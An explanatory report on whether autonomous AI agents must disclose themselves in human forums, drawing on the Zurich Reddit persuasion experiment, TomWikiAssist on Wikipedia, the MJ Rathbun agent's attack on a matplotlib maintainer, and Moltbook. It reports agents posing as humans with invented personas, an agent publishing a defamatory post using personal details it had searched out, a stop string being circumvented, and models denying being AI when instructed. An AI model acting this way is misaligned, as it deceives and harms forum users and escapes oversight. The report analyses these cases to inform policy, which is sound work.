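# Whether Autonomous AI Agents Should Disclose Themselves in Human Forums, and How Disclosure Can Be Enforced

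## What would it mean for an agent to disclose itself in a forum?

AI agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Some now hold accounts in online communities that people built for each other, where they post, argue, edit articles and submit code. Some of these accounts are labeled as AI, but others pass for people. Disclosure means telling the people in a forum that an account is an AI and, in stronger versions, who operates it. People disagree about whether agents should have to disclose themselves and whether a forum, a platform or a state could make them.

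### Agents, operators and social bots

For a forum, the useful definition of an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through accounts and tools without a person approving each action. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, and even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a model's control over its own process and tools. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. An image classifier has little agency because it only produces an output, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday has considerably more.

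*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 commercial products and includes a system only if it meets all four of its criteria for an agent. The system must work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions across different tasks. A program that can log in to a forum and post there meets the third criterion because it changes a place that other people use, while a chatbot that only talks to its own user does not.

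The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and could stop it. An agent usually has several parties behind it. Chan and colleagues distinguish the developer who builds the system, the deployer who runs it and serves it to others, and the user who gives it instructions. (The EU AI Act has its own legal terms, provider and deployer.) A hobbyist who runs an agent at home on a rented model is its operator, and so is a company that runs one on a support forum. For a moderator with a complaint, the operator is the one to contact, because the firm that trained the model may not know what instructions the agent is following.

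A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or mostly by itself, and agents are the newest kind. Researchers have not settled on a definition, which makes their findings hard to compare, according to the Social Science Research Council, though most definitions agree that an algorithm controls the account. Older bots follow a script that a programmer wrote in advance, such as answering with a certain sentence whenever someone types a certain word. EU guidelines exclude the simplest automatic replies, such as out-of-office emails, from the legal definition of an AI system, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act* (2026). An agent gets a goal instead of a script and works out its posts as it goes, so even its operator may not know what it will write next. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this flexibility breaks older detection methods'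 assumption that bots behave in steady and repetitive ways.

*Botender* (2025), a study of how online communities might design their own bots, describes the jobs bots do there as varied and important. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University describe a bot as neither good nor bad until someone puts it to use. A general duty to disclose would cover helpful bots as well as spammers' bots.

### From spell-checking to unattended posting

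Between a person who types every word and an agent that posts while its operator sleeps there is a range of mixed cases. Take a reply in a forum about bicycle repair:

| Step | What happens | Who chooses the words | Who decides to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking | A person writes the reply and software corrects the spelling | Person | Person |
| AI editing | A person writes a draft and a model rephrases it | Both | Person |
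| AI drafting | A person gives a model the idea and pastes in the result | Model | Person |
| Approved posting | Software finds the thread and writes a reply, and a person approves it | Model | Person, on the software's suggestion |
| Unattended posting | Software finds the thread, writes the reply and posts it | Model | Software |

Only unattended posting involves an agent in the strict sense. But the same software can switch from approved to unattended posting if its operator turns approvals off. Staufer and colleagues, who use a lower threshold that includes systems that still work jointly with a user, found that a single chat product can range from answering questions to acting alone on the web. A moderator can therefore infer very little from a product's name about whether a post was unattended.

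*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) offers a finer scale, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. At the lowest of five levels, the user directs every action. At the second, the user and agent plan and work together; at the third, the agent leads and consults the user; and at the fourth, it stops only for approval of risky steps. At the highest, the user can only watch and pull an emergency switch. (The paper calls the user at the lowest level the "operator", a different sense of the word from the one used here.) The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. Feng and colleagues also ask how to keep approval from becoming meaningless. Someone who clicks "approve" on two hundred drafts an hour is not really supervising the agent, and the forum cannot tell.

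A disclosure rule would need a line somewhere on this range. Communities have already drawn lines for other purposes, in quite different places. The discussion site Hacker News tells its members not to post "generated comments or AI-edited comments", which puts the line just past spell-checking. Its moderator, who posts as dang, says that most of the site's rules have a lot of grey area and that the moderators consciously avoid making them precise. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any software they like if they read and review the result before asking anyone else to. They must label contributions that contain substantial amounts of machine-generated content, and the project bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval.

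Reddit's site-wide policies are looser and do not prohibit AI-written posts, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, finds pasted ChatGPT text annoying but is unsure what to call it. Search Engine Journal quotes him as saying that it "feels like a bot, but there's a human behind the idea". He also does not want to ban labeled agents, according to Sources' *Steve Huffman on why AI won't kill Reddit*.

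Where to draw the line depends on what readers want from the forum. If they want another person's own words, they lose that as soon as a model starts to rephrase. If they want someone who has read the thread and can answer for the reply, they lose that only when nobody approves the post any more. A line drawn at rephrasing would also cover many ordinary people, including those who write in a second language, and LLVM accommodates them by allowing translation and copy-editing tools. For disclosure by agents, as opposed to rules about AI writing in general, the more natural place to draw the line is where human approval ends.

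### What there is to disclose

Discussions of disclosure often conflate three facts: that the account is an AI, who operates it, and that a machine wrote a particular text. A person may paste in an answer from ChatGPT, and an agent may repost a paragraph that its operator wrote, so knowing whether an account is an AI does not establish whether a machine wrote a given post. An account labelled only "AI" could belong to a university laboratory, an advertiser or a teenager.

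LLVM's policy lets contributors label text produced with AI help by adding a line beginning "Assisted-by:" to the note that accompanies a change. The stated purpose is to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the code came from a machine. The "agent identifiers" proposed by Chan and colleagues would apply to the actor instead of the text. They would indicate whether an AI is involved in an interaction and which one, and they would cover everything the agent does, including actions that leave no text.

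Who operates the agent may be the most useful of these facts. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argues that as AI-generated content spreads, knowing that something came from an AI will no longer help much in deciding whether to trust it. Knowing whose AI it was would help more. Chan suggests that an AI company could do this without publishing anyone's name, by marking each action with the company's identifier and a pseudonymous tag for the user. A platform that spots abuse would report the tag to the company, which could then cut off the user.

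### Three forms of disclosure

A profile label is a visible mark on an account. Reddit planned to show its label, "[App]", on the profiles of automated accounts from 31 March 2026 (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Labels take little effort to add, but *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two weaknesses: whoever deploys the system can leave the label off, and readers who see labels all day stop noticing them.

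An agent can also disclose itself in the conversation, either at the start or when someone asks. Gausen and colleagues favour disclosure on request, and want developers to train it into the model so that it works wherever the model runs. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, by asking in twenty different wordings whether the model was an AI. When instructed only to be a helpful assistant, most disclosed nearly every time. Giving the model a human persona reduced the rate to under 50% in most cases, and an explicit order never to admit being an AI reduced it to below 1.5% in all cases. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but in these tests whoever wrote the instructions could suppress disclosure, and in a forum the operator writes them. Disclosure on request is also less useful in threads, because most readers never reply and so never ask.

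The remaining form is a machine-readable credential, which software checks on the reader's behalf. In the simplest version, Chan explains, an agent's request to a website would include a line such as "AI_generated: True", which anyone could delete or fake. A digital signature makes the credential harder to fake. The AI company signs it with a secret key, and the website uses a matching public key to confirm who made it and that nobody has altered it since. But an operator can still remove the credential altogether, and a platform may receive it and never show it to readers.

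Few products did any of this by default at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

### Human forums and what they run short of

A human forum is a place where people talk or work with other people, and where readers ordinarily assume that a person is behind each contribution. Discussion boards, social networks, wikis and open-source software projects all count. Moltbook does not, because it is a site populated by AI agents, and nobody there needs a label to know that agents write the posts. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 73,899 posts from Moltbook with 189,838 from Reddit, in five matched pairs of communities, and found the agents' writing emotionally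 flatter and more given to assertion than to exploring a question. The gap was widest in communities for emotional support.

Human forums depend heavily on the attention of volunteers. Fast Company Middle East notes that unpaid moderators have made many of the decisions about how Reddit communities run. Under LLVM's policy, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers take to review it, and one that falls short is "extractive". Maintainers used to look at almost anything a stranger sent in, because the effort of writing it was a sign that the stranger might stay. With a language model, that effort can be close to nothing, while the review takes as long as ever. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* records a rise in such nuisance contributions during 2025. The project also forbids AI tools on the easy tasks it sets aside for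 beginners, because those tasks are meant to help newcomers learn.

Trust is also scarce. Gausen and colleagues warn that people who might at any moment be talking to a hidden AI may become constantly suspicious, which is tiring and leads them to suspect humans too. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a deaf woman named Campbell, for whom writing was a lifeline as a child and who now posts in Reddit communities about consciousness and Jungian psychology. Other users keep telling her that her comments are not her own.

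### Counting a detector's mistakes

When accounts do not disclose, a forum has to guess which ones are bots. Campbell's case is what researchers call a false positive, a human account that someone has wrongly flagged as a bot. People who test bot detectors also use four other measures. Suppose a forum has ten accounts, four bots and six people, and a detector flags five accounts, three of which are bots.

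- The base rate is the share of all the accounts that are bots: 4 in 10, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots: 3 in 5, or 60%. The other two flags are false positives.
- Recall is the share of all the bots that the detector flagged: 3 in 4, or 75%.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it comes to 0.67.

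The harmonic mean is well below the ordinary average when precision and recall are far apart. A detector that flagged all ten accounts would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.40. The ordinary average of those is 0.70, but the F1 score is only 0.57.

A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of accounts that are bots. The detector above catches three-quarters of the bots and wrongly flags a third of the people. On a forum of 1,000 accounts where 10% are bots, it flags 75 bots and 300 people. Its precision falls from 60% to 20%, although the detector itself has not changed. A base rate of 10% is realistic. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers put the share at about 20% among more than 200 million users who discussed seven world events. When bots are a small minority,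 plain accuracy, the share of all accounts that a detector gets right, can be very misleading. On the same forum, a detector that never flagged anybody would be 90% accurate.

### Two separate questions

Whether disclosure should be required depends on what people in a forum are owed and how a rule would burden those with decent reasons to keep quiet. Whether anyone can enforce it against operators who prefer to hide depends mostly on evidence and incentives. The answers can differ. An operator with nothing to gain from deception will probably follow a clear rule even if nobody checks, while one who profits from passing as human will leave off the label and tell the model to deny being an AI. Hacker News has treated the two questions separately for some time. Generated text is not allowed there, dang writes, and how to enforce that is "a separate question, of course, but the rule exists."

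## What has happened when agents joined human communities?

The public record of AI accounts in human forums is short. It consists mostly of accounts whose operators admitted using AI or whose writing gave them away, because undetected agents go unrecorded. The best-documented early case is an experiment on Reddit. The cases that followed in early 2026 involved agents working with far less supervision.

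### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit community of almost 4 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public tally of changed minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used it to test how persuasive language models are, without telling anyone there.

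Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure. Software picked out new posts that needed no knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned each one at random to one of three treatments:

- In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised treatment, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models writing the reply received those guesses.
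- In the community-aligned treatment, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content and approved each post, so these accounts were not quite agents in the strict sense, but readers could not see that approval.

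According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%. The abstract reports higher rates for a smaller set of 478 observations. The team had commented on 1,061 posts and discarded those that were later deleted.

| Treatment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
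|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised rate would put an individual user in the 99th percentile. But the personalised and generic intervals overlap almost completely, so the team gained little measurable benefit from searching people's histories for their ethnicity and politics.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because many of the AI comments relied on invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The team had allowed this, and Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs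 about AI, quotes a prompt in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that forbade lying about facts but let the model "make up a persona". He suggests that debaters who can invent a fitting biography for every argument might beat honest ones, whether they are humans or machines. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the study did not control for other bots in the forum, so the models may sometimes have been persuading other models.

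The experiment also hid the AI in all three treatments, so the results cannot show how many deltas the same comments would have won if they had been labeled as AI-generated. The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

According to the abstract, no user ever voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. Reddit's own systems did better. Alpert and Adams report that the researchers disclosed 34 accounts, of which Reddit removed 21. The order of events is somewhat unclear, but a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. If Reddit detected all 21 accounts itself, its recall was 62%. Outsiders can't calculate its precision because they don't know how many human accounts the same filters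 removed. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had not known about the experiment, which is compatible with the removals because a filter can flag an account as fake without revealing who runs it or why.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and apologised, but argued that the importance of the topic justified it. The moderators rejected this argument. In CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post that told users about the experiment, they wrote that they would have refused permission if asked, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. Research Live reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow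 the platform's rules in full, but that this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team later switched from the "values based" arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. An interview in Horizons' *Point of view* is more permissive, accepting that a study may sometimes go without participants' consent if no other method can answer the question. Even then, researchers should tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data, and they need the consent of whoever runs the community.

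The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. The team later apologised again and decided not to publish. The university never officially released the team members' names, citing privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Still, the moderators could complain to an institution that was able to investigate and issue a warning.

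### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as AI-written and flagged it on 6 March. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own through a computer and online accounts. It then added a notice to its profile saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources.

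That notice clearly disclosed the AI, but it came after the edits and named the software as responsible. In any case, Wikipedia's rules forbid writing new articles from scratch with a language model. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account.

A few days later, the editor who had blocked it asked what the bot had been for. The agent answered at length and volunteered the full name of its supposed operator. This was awkward for the editors, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity and they could not tell whether the name was correct. The Wikipedian contacted someone believed to be the operator but had received no reply when the article appeared.

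Someone appeared to be monitoring the agent. When an editor posted the stop string again, it had no effect, and a search of the agent's public code history showed that the operator had changed the code since the string was last used. The agent then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and lost the right to edit even its own discussion page. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent continued on a blog, where it objected to being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its topics.

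Some editors suspected that a person was pretending to be a bot. One of them replied that this would make no difference to what Wikipedia should do. That is true of blocking the account, but much less true of complaining to the person responsible.

On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes. The account stopped editing without ever explaining itself, and Wikipedia blocked it.

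### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

A month before TomWikiAssist, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Volunteers maintain the library, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The account identified itself as an AI agent running on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) noticed that its profile on GitHub, which hosts the project's code, also had a row of the crustacean emoji associated with that software.

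Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request. Matplotlib's maintainers want a human behind each contribution who can show that they understand it, and Shambaugh had written up this task to help beginners start contributing. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh in the title and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent had searched the web for his personal information and presented made-up details as fact. The agent linked to the post in the GitHub discussion and told him to judge the code, not the coder. It later apologized, but the post stayed online.

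The post persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to the full discussion. The maintainers later decided that the agent's proposed improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

Shambaugh could tell that the rant came from an agent and not from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him, so he could respond sensibly. But he did not know whose agent it was, and it went on submitting code to other projects while he appealed for its owner to come forward.

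Activity data published on The Shamblog show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The regular activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, since an operator could have messaged the agent at any point.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In an account quoted by Shambaugh on The Shamblog, the operator describes a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator's messages were five or ten words long, such as "respond how you want", and the operator denies ordering the post or reading it before it was published. The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God"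 and contained an instruction not to stand down. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when that instruction had appeared.

The operator had also switched the agent between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything it was doing. This is a problem for Chan's proposal that AI companies tag each action with a pseudonym for the user. Each company would hold the tags for only its own part of the agent's work, and if one company cut off an operator, the operator could switch to another. No company would tag the actions of models that people run on their own computers.

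Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

- **75%:** the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval.
- **20%:** the operator told it to, or saw the post coming and approved it.
- **5%:** a person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand, and pretended to be an agent.

He supports the first explanation by citing the speed of the research and writing, the contrast between the agent's polished prose and the operator's misspelled message, and the apology, which a troll would have had little reason to write. The evidence against it is that the operator is anonymous, waited six days and may have made up the whole account, including the personality file. Willison thought the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent but also trivial to prompt. The odds are his own judgement, and he was the target, but he lays out the evidence on each side. In both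 of the likelier explanations, someone set the agent running and could have stopped it, so the choice between them matters less for deciding who should answer for the post.

### Knowing it is an AI and knowing who is behind it

The cases differ in what people in the forum knew, and when they knew it:

| Case | When the forum learned that AI was involved | Who could be held to account |
|---|---|---|
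| Zurich accounts | After the experiment, from the researchers | The university, though the researchers stayed unnamed |
| TomWikiAssist | Within days, after editors flagged its writing | Possibly the person the agent named, whom nobody had confirmed |
| HermeneuticMind | When editors suspected it | Nobody known |
| MJ Rathbun | From its profile, before the attack | Nobody for six days, then an anonymous operator |

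Disclosure helps readers decide how to take a message from an AI. A poster on r/ChangeMyView could have discounted a survivor's story if they had known that the survivor did not exist. Willison recalls that Meta's AI once claimed in a Facebook group to have a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. The claim was absurd, but the post was clearly labelled as Meta AI, so parents could see what they were reading and which company to blame.

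An answerable operator instead helps people get the behaviour stopped and the damage repaired. Shambaugh had the AI disclosure but no answerable operator. The Reddit moderators eventually had an institution to pursue, but only after people had spent months arguing with invented characters.

An operator's name is useful only if it comes from the operator or from someone who has checked it, because an agent may get it wrong. TomWikiAssist may have named the wrong person, in which case its disclosure harmed a bystander. MJ Rathbun, in a comment that Shambaugh considered confused, wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments, but also that it had deployed itself.

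People could hold the news site Ars Technica accountable for its coverage of the attack in a way that nobody could with MJ Rathbun. The site's article included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Readers knew which publication to be angry with, the site admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

To support his 5% estimate, Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study, which he summarises as showing that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots. People certainly could pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, security researchers found its database unprotected. It showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone could post as any of those agents, but it is much harder to establish how many people did.

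*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) relies on the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, check the site and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post immediately disrupts that schedule. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between each account's posts. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3.

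Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous, including talk of machine consciousness and a crustacean religion, started with a clearly autonomous account.

This does not show that 54% of the activity came from people posing as agents, because the figure counts accounts and leaves out the 82% that posted fewer than five times. "Human-influenced" also covers an operator who tells an agent to write something, even though a model writes the post. An unreliable computer could also produce irregular gaps between posts. Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and the wording of the posts had no significant relationship to their timing.

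The main remaining check on the method is a shutdown in early February. When the site came back, operators had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular. Li takes this as confirmation, because the regular agents had to wait for their operators to notice. But Li also reports that regular accounts rose from 9.2% of active accounts before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li attributes this rise to regular accounts not needing a manual login, which contradicts the first explanation. The safest reading is that just over half of the accounts that posted often enough to measure kept an irregular schedule, and that people prompted an unknown share of them.

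Later research on Moltbook has the same problem. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied how accounts there talk about identity without independently checking that all of them were non-human. The same doubt applies to Goyal and colleagues' comparison of Moltbook with Reddit, at least where they treat Moltbook posts as agents' unprompted writing.

Moltbook has since tried to keep people out with a test that only an AI should pass. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that Moltbook briefly suspended an account called eudaemon_0 after it failed the test, then reinstated it. In eleven days, the account had posted 6,224 comments, almost half of them less than five seconds after the previous one. It posted some pairs of comments, each longer than 500 characters, only milliseconds apart. If a site built for agents can mistake such an account for a person, proving that an account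 is a machine is also harder than it sounds.

### Covert campaigns and harassment later in 2026

By September 2026, the reported operators of agents included governments' adversaries as well as hobbyists and academics. A New York Times passage quoted by JamesWNeal (2026) on the social network Mastodon cites US officials who said that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of influence campaigns, from creating the fake accounts to coordinating their messages. The officials called it one of the first times that agents had done this. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally prevent it. Unlike TomWikiAssist's operator, people who run covert campaigns have a strong reason to keep their agents from disclosing themselves.

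Harassment by agents is harder to track. In November, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026), who studies online communities, linked to Shambaugh's post and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias expects more such harassment, some directed by people and some unintended.

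## What are the arguments for and against requiring disclosure?

The idea of requiring machines to identify themselves is older than the agents that now post in forums. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a law that would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else. Each system would also have to identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another AI. The name refers to Alan Turing and to a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Parliament repealed that law in 1896, and Walsh accepts that society may also repeal an AI version once people are used to the technology. Because forum readers arrive at different times, an agent there would have to be identified by a label that stays on the account or the post.

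Walsh admits that some deceptions might do good. Interactive fiction could be more engaging, and robots might be better companions for old people, if they passed for human. He also calls computer-generated text a grey area, since a table of share prices may need no notice but a football report perhaps does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. He calls AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wants to outlaw both making them and passing them along. A forged banknote harms more people than the shopkeeper who accepts it, because everyone grows warier of real notes. Dennett expects a similar loss of trust even if people learn to expose the fakes. He also fears that whoever controls them could manipulate voters, and democracy depends on voters' informed consent. He proposes a watermark like those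 on most currencies, with "horrific penalties" for disabling it.

Some commenters on Daily Nous thought this contradicted Dennett's own view that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict its behaviour. They asked why a chatbot would be a fake if it is useful to treat it as a believer. Another commenter answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. That seems right, because an agent might have beliefs in some sense and still not be the neighbour or fellow patient that a reader takes it for.

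### Arguments for a duty to disclose

The simplest argument for requiring disclosure is that people can't consent to talking with an AI if they think it is a person. They decide what to reveal, whom to believe and whether to reply partly by who they think they are talking to, and in a human forum they assume it is a person. The operator of an unlabelled agent knows this belief is false and ought to correct it. Gausen and colleagues add that people who don't know they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information or trust its advice too much.

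One reply is that people on pseudonymous forums already know they can't verify who anyone is, and some enjoy the uncertainty. Lamo and Calo's *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) mentions @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts ideas for strange stories. Making its creator say whether a person writes them would interfere with the art. This is a decent reason to exempt places where the audience knows that the uncertainty is part of the entertainment. It is a weak reason to exempt the Zurich accounts, because people reading a stranger's story of abuse had not agreed to that kind of entertainment.

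A second argument for disclosure is that volunteers should be able to find out whether they are helping an agent before they spend the effort. They help strangers because they expect a person to learn something and perhaps to stay. An agent will not become a maintainer, so much of the help is wasted on it. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh explains that he spent longer preparing the matplotlib task for a beginner than it would have taken to make the change himself.

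However, public help also benefits later readers, and many human beginners leave after one question too. Shambaugh wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun mostly for future agents that might read the page. But he knew he was replying to an agent when he chose to do so, and the argument for disclosure is only that people should know this before deciding whether to reply.

Readers also need disclosure so that they can leave agents out when judging how widely an opinion is held. They treat agreement among many independent people as evidence of what people in general think, but one operator can run many agents. Chan warns that people could mistake even the agents' likes and shares for genuine opinion.

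Lamo and Calo doubt that labels would achieve this, because much of the harm comes from volume. Labelled bots can still pad a politician's following, push a topic onto a list of trends or flood a discussion with nonsense. A platform could fix the first two problems by leaving labelled accounts out of its counts, but that would not stop the flooding. A label that only reads "AI" also would not reveal that fifty accounts have the same operator. The argument from numbers therefore supports disclosing operators, or at least which accounts share one, rather than just labelling accounts as AI.

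Another argument for disclosure is that operators should be reachable when their agents misbehave, because software can't pay damages and a victim such as Shambaugh can't pursue an operator who stays hidden. Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and law all rest on the assumption that people can trace an action to an individual. He writes on The Shamblog that whoever deploys an OpenClaw agent is responsible for it in theory, but in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on.

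One argument against requiring operators to identify themselves is that forums already deal with anonymous human troublemakers by blocking their accounts. Shambaugh responds that agents increase the scale of harm, because someone who could once ruin a few lives at a time could use a hundred agents to harm thousands of people. That justifies having a way to reach the operator, but not necessarily making the operator's name public. A platform could hold the contact details and release them only after a serious complaint.

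### Arguments against

In complaining about matplotlib, MJ Rathbun argued that maintainers should judge code by its quality, and many people agree. On this view, a forum exists to collect good contributions, and who made a contribution doesn't affect how good it is. A label tempts readers to judge the author instead, so requiring labels makes the forum worse at finding good contributions. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a post by a Hacker News user, calls this a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an argument by its source. astral100, which describes itself as a labelled AI agent that helped to write a disclosure standard, complains in an essay that a label "gives the viewer permission to stop thinking". There is some evidence for this worry. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief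 in the accompanying posts even when the claims were true.

The argument holds for anything readers can check for themselves, such as a proof or a piece of code, but it fails for testimony. If someone writes that a drug gave them headaches, the evidence is that a person took the drug and noticed the headaches, so a reader has good reason to ask who is speaking. Checking also takes time, so a reviewer with forty submissions and one free evening will reasonably use what they know about the source to decide where to start.

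astral100 also argues that spam is a problem of behaviour, since a person who butts into every thread is as annoying as an agent that does the same, and moderators can mute either. The essay concedes that this "undersells the real challenges of scale and coordination".

A more troubling objection is that requiring labels on AI-written text would fall hardest on people who need AI to write, including some disabled people and many who write in a second language, even though they have deceived nobody. Readers may think less of labelled writing, and these writers can't easily do without the help. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that mandatory bot labels could create problems for voice-to-text programs. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites research in which people judged employees who used AI help to be less competent,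 less motivated and less hireable than those who had human help.

Hacker News bars AI-edited comments partly out of concern for people who use AI to fix their English. dang has seen users get flamed for using ChatGPT to correct their grammar, and wants to spare them that. dang writes that non-native speakers nearly always do fine in their own English, but that a nervous newcomer couldn't know this. Another user objected that people notice only the clumsy cases, so they can't tell how many comments AI has harmlessly corrected. Even kelnos, a user who wants comments to come entirely from a human brain, would make an exception for someone worried about a language barrier.

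Most of this objection disappears if the rule covers agents instead of AI text. Someone who dictates a comment, reads it and posts it is not running an agent and would have nothing to disclose. The remaining risk is that other users will accuse them anyway, as they accused Campbell on Reddit.

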